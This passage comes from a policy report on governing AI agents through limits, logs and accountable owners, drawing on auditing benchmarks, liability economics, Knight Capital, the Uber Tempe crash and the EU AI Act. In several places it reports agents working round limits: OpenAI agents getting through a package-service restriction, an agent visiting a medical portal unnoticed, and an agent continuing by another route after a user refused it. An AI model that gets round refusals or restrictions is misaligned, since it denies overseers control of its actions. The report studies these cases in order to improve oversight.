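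These participants were not full owners, since nobody would question them about their rules. The differences are also uncertain, and the gap with the group that judged every action could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 32 points. But the experiment shows how someone can fill in a policy without deciding much. If the email agent's owner sets every rule to "ask", protection still depends on how carefully an approver reads each request.

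The product may also give the owner little choice over the agent's limits. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only frequent prompts or an automated reviewer that users can barely influence. An owner who doesn't have time to answer the prompts is then responsible for limits that somebody else has effectively set.

### Before, during and after

Nian and colleagues argue that an auditor can't learn everything from a single point in time, because settings don't show how an agent behaves, a checkpoint covers only the calls that pass through it, and a later investigator can't recover what nobody recorded.

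The incidents at OpenAI fit this argument. Agents found a way through the package service only once they were running, and staff discovered the visit to the Australian Medicare portal only when they searched records of past activity. Telukunta and colleagues report that 82% of the production failures they studied involved more than one layer of an organisation's controls, though that figure depends on their shaky coding of secondary causes.

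The argument does not show that a company should divide its effort equally. Nian and colleagues judge that a checkpoint directly supports four of the five conditions for a usable record and partly supports the fifth, tracing responsibility. Inspection before launch at most partly supports any of them, so a company that could adopt only one of these measures should probably choose the checkpoint.

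The argument also leaves out the owner. An auditor could find which person or component caused the leak, but the company might have nobody with the authority to fix it. An organisation can also have limits, records and named owners for its own agents and still miss part of a failure. Reid and colleagues describe failures that arise between different organisations' agents, which no single organisation's controls cover.

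CatchBench comes closest to a direct test, though it shares three authors with Nian and colleagues' paper. It scores auditing methods on the evidence available at each stage.

| Evidence | What the method has to work out | Best score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings before a run | Which permissions are unnecessary | 0.695 | 0.601 |
| Coding run in progress | Whether the run will fail | 0.818 | 0.483 |
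| Finished coding run | Whether the run failed | 0.850 | 0.483 |
| Customer-service run in progress | Whether the run will fail | 0.645 | 0.498 |
| Finished customer-service run | Whether the run failed | 0.665 | 0.498 |
| Finished run that failed | Which step went wrong | 0.452 | 0.119 |

The score for settings combines how many unnecessary permissions a method finds with how many of its alarms are correct, and its baseline is the score from flagging every permission. For predicting or detecting failure, the score is the chance that a method ranks a failed run above a successful one, so guessing gives about 0.5. The last row shows the share of runs in which the method picks the right step.

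Scores can be compared between unfinished and finished runs of the same kind, but not between different questions. Having the complete transcript improved scores only slightly, which suggests that much of the evidence of failure appears before the end of a run. The table understates the difference, however, because the scores for runs in progress are averaged over four points in the run, one of which is the end.

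The low scores on finished runs are a bigger problem for anyone relying on logs. Even with the whole transcript, the best method was not much better than chance on customer-service tasks. Zhao and colleagues also define failure as not completing the task, which is different from taking an out-of-scope action. Their results therefore support the claim that different kinds of evidence help answer different questions, but they don't show that using all three stages prevents more harm.

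### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how the value of one mechanism depends on the others. Nobody has measured its inputs for working agents, so the numbers below are only an illustration. The expected loss from one action is

p(1 − c)(1 − dr)H.

Here *p* is the chance that the agent makes a harmful attempt, and *c* is the share of such attempts that limits block. Reviewers notice a share *d* of the unblocked attempts in time to reverse a share *r* of the damage. *H* is the harm from one unblocked attempt if nobody reverses any of it.

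Suppose *p* is 0.001, *c* is 0.9, *d* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.8. The daily figures assume 20,000 actions, with *H* at $1,000.

| Arrangement | Expected loss per action | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| Limits and review | 0.00006H | $1,200 |
| Limits without review (*d* = 0) | 0.0001H | $2,000 |
| Review without limits (*c* = 0) | 0.0006H | $12,000 |
| Neither | 0.001H | $20,000 |
| Limits and review, but irreversible damage (*r* = 0) | 0.0001H | $2,000 |

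Limits matter more in this example because they block 90% of attempts, while review undoes only 40% of the remaining damage (0.5 × 0.8). Review saves $800 a day when the limits are in place and $8,000 when they are not. Good limits reduce what a company gains from review, so a company with very good limits might reasonably spend less on reading logs.

But the formula treats blocking and noticing as independent, and they often aren't. If the checkpoint writes the only log, switching off the checkpoint also ends the review, and the daily loss rises to $20,000 instead of $12,000. Review can also improve the limits. If reviewers' findings raise *c* from 0.9 to 0.95, the loss halves to $600.

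When *r* is zero, as with the leaked email, *d* has no effect, and review can only help prevent the next leak. In this example, raising *c* to 0.95 would still cut the loss from $2,000 to $1,000.

Stronger limits might also make people complacent. If *c* rises to 0.95 but everyone stops reading the log, the loss is $1,000 a day, which is still less than the original $1,200. If *c* rises only to 0.92, the loss is $1,600, so the company would have lost less with weaker limits and attentive staff. The two losses are equal when *c* is 0.94. Even if staff stay attentive, *d* may fall, because limits tend to stop the obvious attempts and leave the ones that look normal.

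The owner has no separate term because an owner prevents loss by changing the other terms. Removing an impossible task lowers *p*, narrowing access raises *c*, and giving someone time to read the log raises *d*. The daily loss stays at $1,200 if the owner is only a name in a register, but falls to $260 if the owner halves *p* and raises *c* to 0.95 and *d* to 0.6.

The formula leaves out the useful work that tighter limits prevent. It also leaves out whether an injured customer gets an explanation or compensation, so a named owner may still be worth having where the formula shows no benefit.

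### How the mechanisms can undermine each other

A customer suing the company that owns an agent can use the company's log as evidence, which gives the company a reason to record fewer details or delete them sooner. Suppose a leak would cost the company $100,000 in damages if the customer won, and a detailed log raises the customer's chance of winning from 50% to 90%. The log then adds $40,000 to the damages the company can expect to pay.

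It is plausible, but not yet shown, that deployers log less because their logs could be used against them in court. Nian and colleagues answer objections about the cost and invasiveness of logs, but not about legal exposure. California's use of what it says are OpenAI's own admissions shows that information from a company can strengthen a case against it, but not that deployers log less as a result. A log can also clear a company that did nothing wrong, and courts can penalise missing evidence, so legal exposure could either encourage or discourage logging.

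Fear of blame could also distort the limits owners set. An owner who is blamed for every accident and gets no credit for useful work has a reason to restrict the agent too much. Another might approve everything, believing that a signed form offers some protection. Both reactions are plausible, but there is no evidence about agents' owners.

Software practitioners approve many agent requests, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, which are different from trying to avoid blame. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the intended boundary. An owner who tightens limits out of fear may get more of these workarounds, and would need a good log to notice them.

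There is better evidence that a full log can exist with very little review, as with OpenAI's records of the Medicare visit. That case does not prove that having the records made staff less attentive. Skitka's flight experiment makes this more believable, because people with an automated aid missed far more of the events it failed to report than people without one.

A checkpoint that makes each agent safer could still leave the owner with more to supervise than one person can manage. Telukunta and colleagues argue that when a company makes agents easier to launch, it gets more of them, and the possible interactions grow faster than the number of agents. Fifty agents form 1,225 possible pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. These counts are a worst case, because most pairs will never interact.

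### Rules beforehand or liability afterwards

Economists have long studied a similar choice in law, where a government can require precautions in advance or make people pay for the harm they cause. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations for making that choice. The last column of the table below applies them to agents.

| Consideration | Rules in advance work better when | Liability works better when | AI agents |
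|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The authority understands the risk better | The people running the activity understand it better | Deployers know what their agents can reach, but developers and regulators may know more about how models misbehave |
| Ability to pay | The harm could exceed the responsible party's assets | The party can pay in full | Rules suit hobbyists and small firms whose agents could do great damage |
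| Chance of a claim | Victims can't trace the harm or have little reason to sue | The source is obvious and suing is worthwhile | This depends heavily on records |
| Administrative cost | Checking everyone is cheap | Harm is rare, so few cases arise | Checking every trivial agent would be wasteful |

The same reasoning applies inside a company, where a security team can set one rule for every agent or let owners choose their own limits and answer for the results. A single rule will be too strict for some agents and too loose for others, but owners may personally bear little of the harm from a mistake.

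In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell turns the problems of payment and claims into a formula. A party that could cause harm *h*, has assets *y* and faces a chance *q* of being sued will take precautions as if the harm were only

q × min(h, y),

where min means the smaller of the two amounts. A solvent company that could cause a $100,000 leak and has a 50% chance of having to pay acts as if the leak would cost $50,000. If better records raise that chance to 90%, the figure becomes $90,000. The $40,000 that made the company reluctant to keep a log is also what would make it more careful.

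For a hobbyist with $20,000, the same improvement raises the figure only from $10,000 to $18,000, so a limit required in advance would help more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that large firms can also be unable to pay for the harm they cause. It cites strong evidence from environmental liability that parties in this position behave differently, and finds that compulsory insurance can improve results.

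Shavell's numerical example shows when to combine rules with liability. Each party could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, but the authority can't tell which parties are riskier, so it has to set one standard for all. If it relies on rules alone, the best standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on precautions. When parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, liability alone works better than that rule. Using both works better still, with the required spending lowered to $70, because most parties spend more than that anyway to avoid liability. When parties have $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, the $86.12 rule works best, and adding liability gains nothing.

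For agents, this supports using both for companies that can pay and leave usable records, and relying mainly on rules for operators who are anonymous or have few assets.

### A minimum when nobody knows the standard

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give a reason for using both that does not depend on bankruptcy or missing lawsuits. Under negligence law, a company pays only if a court finds that it took too little care. It often has to choose its precautions without knowing what the court will demand. In the 1987 working paper by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, the company's expected cost is

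C(x) + A(x)R(x).

Here *x* is the level of care, *C* is its cost, *A* is the expected cost of accidents, and *R* is the chance that a court would find the care inadequate.

More care reduces accidents, but the company counts only part of that saving because it might not have to pay for them, which pushes it towards too little care. More care also reduces *R*, and so the chance of having to pay in full, which pushes it towards too much. The company takes too little care when the legal standard is very uncertain, because one more precaution barely changes *R*. It may take too much when the standard is fairly clear, because a little extra care then makes a finding of negligence much less likely.

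A legal minimum makes companies take more care, which helps when they are taking too little and does harm when they are already taking too much. When a minimum is useful, it should usually be lower than the ideal level of care, because the threat of liability pushes companies above the minimum. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the original proof needed extra assumptions. They call these assumptions mild and say that adding them completes the analysis.

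The law on agents currently looks more uncertain than settled. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) questions whether the usual test of foreseeable harm suits such unpredictable systems, and treats the right standard of care as an open question. Modest minimum requirements, such as confirmation before mass deletion and a basic log of tool calls, could therefore help. Requiring a log would also make it harder for companies to avoid liability by recording nothing. Once courts have decided more cases, the same requirements might help less, because companies would already have reason to be careful.

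Irreversible harm strengthens the case for a minimum standard. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that negligence liability alone can work badly when money can only partly compensate a victim, as after a death or serious injury. The same is true of a leak of medical records, because a payment can't make the information private again.

The case for a low minimum depends on companies remaining liable after they comply. If compliance were a complete defence, everyone in Shavell's example could stop at $70 of precautions, even though the best minimum without liability is $86.12. Shavell notes that American courts did not generally treat compliance as a complete defence at the time of writing, as do Kolstad and colleagues.

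Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, give the best reason for making an exception. Courts make mistakes, and the risk of an unpredictable judgement can discourage useful activity. They argue that compliance should rule out liability in some situations and merely reduce the penalty in others. That makes sense when regulators understand a risk well enough to write a good rule, but it is harder to justify for agents, which can stay within their permissions and still exceed their task. None of the documented incidents depended on a compliance defence, so it is still only plausible that compliance would be used to excuse what an agent did. But the company behind the leaked email could truthfully say that its agent had permission for every step.

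## What have trading algorithms and self-driving cars shown?

Software was making consequential decisions in stock markets and on roads before language models could use tools, and regulators in both fields have required versions of all three mechanisms. Some of these rules are more than ten years old, so there has been time for companies to break them and for officials to add up the costs.

### Limits on orders before they reach an exchange

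By 2010, some American brokers were letting customers' computers send orders straight to the exchanges. A faulty program could commit a firm to more shares than it could pay for before anyone noticed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, responded with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The rule, set out in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), covers brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange, including those that lend their access to customers.

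These firms must have controls that stop orders if they exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, or if their price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The same rule requires firms to keep a written description of the controls and review them at least once a year, and requires the chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply with it.

American rules also tie individual algorithms to named people. Since January 2017, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, has required registration of the people primarily responsible for designing a trading algorithm, significantly changing it or supervising it from day to day. They must pass a traders' exam, and FINRA can discipline them. Programmers who work under their direction do not have to register. It is hard to tell whether registration has made algorithms safer, because the requirement took effect for all firms at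 once and left no comparison group.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces its collapse to a software update in late July 2012. A technician installed the new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

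The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August, the server began filling customers' orders and did not stop when they were complete.

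Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, or nearly 19,000 trades per order. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

Knight had several controls that might seem to cover an accident like this.

| What Knight had | Why it did not stop the orders |
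|---|---|
| Checks on incoming orders | They ran before the orders reached the faulty servers |
| A cap on the price of each order | It did not apply to these orders, which arrived before the market opened |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | Nobody had connected it to the software that sent orders |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It raised no alarm, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |

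The unconnected limit was the most revealing failure. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered almost at once. A threshold that low might also have interrupted ordinary business, because the account temporarily held other positions. But even a stop at $200 million would have triggered within about a minute and a half. Knight also did not compare the orders leaving its servers with those coming in, a simple check that would have caught the fault whatever its cause.

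### Ninety-seven e-mails before the opening bell

An internal system at Knight had begun reporting the fault by e-mail at 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before regular trading began, when other orders, meant for the early session, reached the same faulty installation. It sent 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled" to a group of employees. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the accident by including them in its monitoring.

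Once trading opened, senior staff saw a large position building but could not quickly tell where it came from. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its technicians tried to repair this one while it was still trading.

Knight had another chance to look for gaps after an earlier accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. A company would make the same mistake if, after an agent deleted one of its databases, it protected only that database.

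Naming a responsible person did not help much either. In March 2012, the chief executive signed the required certificate, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar error. They all believed Knight was compliant, because its reviews had mostly listed existing controls and paid little attention to what could go wrong in the order servers.

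The SEC fined Knight $12 million, about 2.6% of what the accident had already cost the company, and made it hire an independent consultant. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC did not bring the case against any individual, so the chief executive's signature did not lead to a personal penalty.

The market access rule had applied to Knight for just over a year, and this was the SEC's first enforcement action under it (SEC, 2013). The case is strong evidence that a legal duty to have limits does not ensure that firms build them into their software. The SEC's explanation of how a working limit would have helped is convincing because the fault is so well understood. Like the catalogues of agent incidents, the case can't show how often limits prevent accidents. *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity*, by Chakrabarty and colleagues, did examine the rule's effects,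 but it measured how easily and cheaply people could trade, not how well the rule stopped mistaken orders.

### An audit trail fourteen years in the making

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves National Market System to Better Track Trades* (2012) quotes Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, as saying that dozens of specialists needed four months to analyse a few hours of trading. Each exchange had its own records, and investigators had to fit them together.

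In July 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build a single record, the Consolidated Audit Trail (SEC, 2012). It tracks every order in American shares and listed options from when a broker receives it through each change, transfer, cancellation and sale. Each firm labels the events it handles, and the system uses the labels to join the events into one history. An investigator tracing a task through several companies' AI agents would need a very similar record.

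According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), the agency approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported the system complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. The plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion in 2024. The SEC had expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The original 2025 budget was more than $248 million, and even after cuts, the 2026 budget was about $156 million.

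The audit trail lets regulators see things they could not easily see before. The older system, which they still use, covers only completed trades, so it misses orders that a trader places to mislead others and then cancels. But this wider coverage does not show how much misconduct the audit trail deters or how much sooner regulators catch it, and there is no comparable American market without the audit trail to compare against. In April 2026, less than two years after the audit trail was finished, the SEC was still asking the public which of its uses were necessary.

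Privacy concerns also changed what the Consolidated Audit Trail contains. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, quotes an industry lobbyist who called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". Since January 2026, it has no longer had to collect customers' names or addresses. Regulators can use a code to follow one customer's trades across the market, but they have to ask the broker who the customer is.

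Ownership of the record was also a problem. The exchanges ran it jointly, and by FINRA's count, four groups of related exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers paid part of the cost but had no vote. On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed running the system itself, using money from Congress and collecting substantially the same data. Comments are open until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

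The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Without accurate clocks, an investigator who combines two firms' records can't always tell which event came first. Even with this rule, two clocks could differ by up to a tenth of a second, long enough for a trading program to send many orders. AI agents act more slowly, but the order of events in their logs can also be unclear if nobody checks the clocks.

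### Naming the managers of British banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by saying that they did not know what was happening below them or that decisions had been collective. Britain responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. It has applied to some firms since 2016 and to others since 2019 (*Client Briefing Note Phase 1 SMCR Changes*, 2026).

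Regulators must approve a firm's most senior managers, and each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The firm must also certify each year that less senior staff are fit for their jobs if their mistakes could seriously harm customers or markets. These staff include people who approve or monitor trading algorithms. The regime comes closer than most to the kind of ownership that could make someone more careful, because managers know their duties in advance and answer to an independent body.

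In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), one of the two regulators that run the regime, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the regulator was asking firms about its own rules and the survey measured opinions, not cases of misconduct. Later consultations found a similar mix of approval and complaint. The PRA's *PS12/26* (2026) describes a "widespread appetite" to simplify the regime without losing its benefits.

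A better evaluation was possible because banks came under the regime three years before most other firms. Researchers could have compared complaints or rule-breaking in the two groups before and after 2016. The comparison would have been flawed, since banks were under unusual scrutiny anyway and the other firms knew the regime would later apply to them, but it would have come closer to separating the effect of naming managers from the effects of other changes after the crisis.

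Regulators have publicly penalised only a handful of senior managers. In 2018, they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Carlos Abarca's case is the most relevant to software. He was chief information officer of TSB when the bank moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022, and in 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to supervise the supplier that ran the move.

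Abarca had not written the software, but he was responsible for checking that the supplier was ready. An agent's owner could reasonably have a similar duty. The fine came five years after the failure, which is slow if the aim is to influence how other managers handle their next project.

The small number of penalties is hard to interpret. Managers may be taking more care, or regulators may find it too difficult to prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps. Firms may also remove managers quietly before a regulator acts.

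Historical evidence comes closer to isolating the effect of personal liability. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), the economists Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880. New marriage laws protected wives' property from their husbands' debts, so bankers who married after a law took effect had less family wealth at stake than those who married before. Banks run by managers with less at stake borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The more exposed bankers stood to lose much of what their families owned, whereas an employee named in a register of agents usually risks far less. The result therefore supports making owners bear consequences more than it supports merely naming them.

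### Fewer names in 2026

The government and the regulators now want to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). Most of the changes in *PS26/6* (2026), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), took effect on 24 April. They simplify matters such as criminal record checks and the maps that show who is responsible for what. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out the larger changes, some of which need new legislation.

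On 22 October, the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people. The FCA expects this to save firms £229.9 million a year (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026), or roughly £1,650 per person. There appears to be no estimate of how much misconduct certification prevents, so the saving is much easier to defend in public than keeping certification.

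The FCA has also proposed letting firms notify it of some senior appointments instead of seeking its approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that unsuitable people could be appointed. The regulator would still know who had been appointed, but would no longer question them before they started.

### A test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reported that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, when it was still more than 100 metres away. But its software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside a crossing.

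Uber had weakened two limits that might have saved Herzberg. The car, a Volvo, came with emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving. Uber's software also delayed its response to an emergency by one second, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. It detected the imminent crash 1.2 seconds before impact, and the delay used up nearly all of that time.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on, varying how the pedestrian moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the others. This is unusually direct evidence about one limit, because the simulations changed the braking and kept the rest much the same. But Volvo had an interest in the result, and the simulations can't show how often its braking would have interfered with Uber's self-driving system in ordinary driving. Uber had switched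 the braking off to avoid that interference.

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if needed. The board found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone for much of the trip and looked up only about a second before the collision. It named this inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

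A camera inside the car recorded the driver, and Uber could have used such recordings to check its drivers for inattention, a common fault. The board found that the company rarely did. Uber also had no safety division or manager responsible for assessing these risks.

Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge imposed three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms.

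Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone fits the criminal outcome well but not perfectly, because Vasquez had real control and could probably have avoided the crash by watching the road. But Uber had chosen to build in the delay, turn off Volvo's automatic braking and use a single driver, and only Vasquez faced criminal charges. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars and left Volvo's braking on. These changes addressed the board's criticisms of the company. The conviction played no part in them, since it came five years after the crash.

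### Moving responsibility out of the seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to become a car's "authorised self-driving entity" and answer for how it drives before the car can legally drive itself. By law, such cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. While the system is driving, the person in the seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as careless driving, but still has to take over when the car gives proper warning and remains responsible for things like insurance.

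If a car breaks traffic law, the regulator can fine the company, order it to make changes or withdraw its authorisation. A company that hides safety information or gives false information commits a crime, and so can the individual it nominated as responsible for that information. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer pays a person injured by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim does not have to prove whose software failed before being paid.

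The Act would not have protected Vasquez, however. It applies to authorised cars, and a test car with a safety driver has not yet been authorised, so the driver would remain responsible. Companies that ask employees to supervise experimental agents are in a similar position. The British approach suggests that a company should not let an employee be blamed for a system until the company has also accepted responsibility for how it was tested.

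There is also no evidence yet on whether the Act makes roads safer. Ministers planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. Even then, crashes could fall because of better software, stricter approval or the company's new liability. All of these would arrive together, so the crash figures alone would not show which one had helped.

### What the recorders added

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash to fractions of a second because the car had stored what its sensors detected and how its software classified it. Ordinary crash recorders in American cars have typically kept only about five seconds of data on things like speed and braking, though a 2024 rule extends this to 20 seconds. Such a recorder could have shown that the car barely slowed, but not that it had detected Herzberg and not classified her as a pedestrian. An agent's log has much the same weakness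 if it keeps tool calls but not their results.

A record helps regulators only if the company hands it over. In October 2023, another driver's car knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi in San Francisco. The taxi, operated by Cruise, hit her, stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise had video of the dragging but left it out of its first reports to the federal safety regulator. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and in 2024 the company admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. The video made it possible to prove the omission, and the power to suspend permits gave California a way to penalize the company.

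Recorders may also change how people drive. Wouters and Bos (2000), in *Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders*, compared commercial vehicle fleets with and without recorders in the Netherlands and Belgium. They estimated that the recorders cut accidents by about 20%, though results differed between fleets. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the audit trail because the study had a comparison group. But the drivers knew that an employer could see the data, so the study measured the combined effect of recording and the prospect of review. It also studied people, who can worry about what a manager will find, so any similar benefit with agents would have to come through the people who set them up.

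### Where agents differ

Trading limits apply to simple numbers, the price and quantity of each order, which software can compare with a threshold in far less than a second. The leaked email had no such number to check. A filter would have had to recognise that a paragraph belonged to the wrong customer, which is closer to the problem Uber's car had in identifying Herzberg than to checking the size of an order.

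Knight's servers also repeated one mistake without looking for a way round anything. AI agents may look for a way round a limit, as OpenAI's did. Experience from trading therefore probably makes simple limits look more reliable than they would be for agents, at least where the agent has other tools.

Financial penalties and permits work partly because the companies involved are few and known. A broker needs registration, and a robotaxi company needs a permit that the state can suspend. But anybody can start an agent at home, as the operator behind the matplotlib attack did, and may have no licence to lose. Harm is also easier to notice in trading and driving. Knight knew within the hour that it had lost a large sum, but a company may never find out that its agent has copied a customer list.

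The British law on cars would need the most adjustment. It can place responsibility on one company because that company controls how the car drives and passengers can't change that. But the deployer of an AI agent can connect it to a customer database, a payment account or another party's agent after the developer has tested it. If the developer were responsible for everything, a business that had opened its whole database to the email agent would have less reason to narrow that access. The deployer would therefore have to be responsible for the permissions it grants, and would need a new authorisation, or at least a new review, when it changed them.

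## What do laws and official guidance ask for?

Lawmakers have written very few binding rules specifically for AI agents. A court or regulator dealing with the leaked email in December 2026 would mostly apply laws about personal data, products or AI in general. The table compares how much weight the main laws and guidance give to limits, records and owners. Many make a firm responsible instead of a named person, so the last column covers both.

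| Instrument | Position in December 2026 | Limits | Records | Owners or responsible firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Heavy | Heavy | Some: overseers need authority, but firms pay the fines |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | In force | Some | Heavy: firms must be able to prove compliance | Heavy, for firms |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | None directly | Some: courts can order disclosure | Heavy, for manufacturers |
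| California's AB 316 | In force | None | None | Heavy: removes one excuse |
| FINRA's advice on agents | Advice to brokers, alongside binding rules | Some | Some | Some |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | Heavy | Some | Heavy |
| Singapore Consensus, principles for agents | Expert advice | Heavy | Heavy | Some |
| Australia's Recommendation 22 | Proposal to the government | None | None | Heavy |

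These ratings reflect how much each text asks for, not how well it works. Apart from data protection law, every text that puts heavy weight on limits or records is either voluntary or has not yet taken effect.

### Europe's logging duty

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. The provider, roughly the developer, has to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. It must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and remove or reduce them through design where technically feasible. It then uses warnings and training to address the risks that remain. Putting design before warnings and training favours limits, although the Act leaves the choice of limits to the provider.

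*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people spot risks, follow the system's performance after sale and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. They include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

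For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which fields serve those purposes. A recruitment agent's log could plausibly meet the duty and still lack a field that an investigator needs. Article 12 also does not require that later changes to the log be detectable. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes regulators as converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Article 12 clearly supports automatic logging, but its wording is weaker on tamper evidence and completeness.

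Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Deployers have the same minimum, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, and must report serious incidents first to the provider, then to the distributor and the regulator. OpenAI took about eight weeks to find its model's visit to the Medicare portal, so six months would have been enough in that case, though it may be too short for a lawsuit.

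The Act comes closest to requiring an owner in its rules on human oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limitations, override it, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to trust automation too much. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so just listing an employee's name in a register would not be enough. But the Act does not require those people to be responsible for the agent's purpose or retirement, and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover fall on the firm.

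None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU postponed them in a regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Regulators have therefore not yet enforced the logging duty, and there is no evidence about whether it reduces harm.

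### Would the email agent count as high-risk?

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* explains that the Act's definitions cover agents, although agents are not a separate legal category. An agent that answers ordinary customer emails would probably fall outside the high-risk list, but it would probably be included if it began deciding which customers could borrow money.

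A developer's marketing can also affect whether an agent counts as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as useful for almost anything is high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the agent ranking job applicants. Many general office agents could therefore count as high-risk, even if their developers never thought of them as recruitment tools. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind courts even when final.

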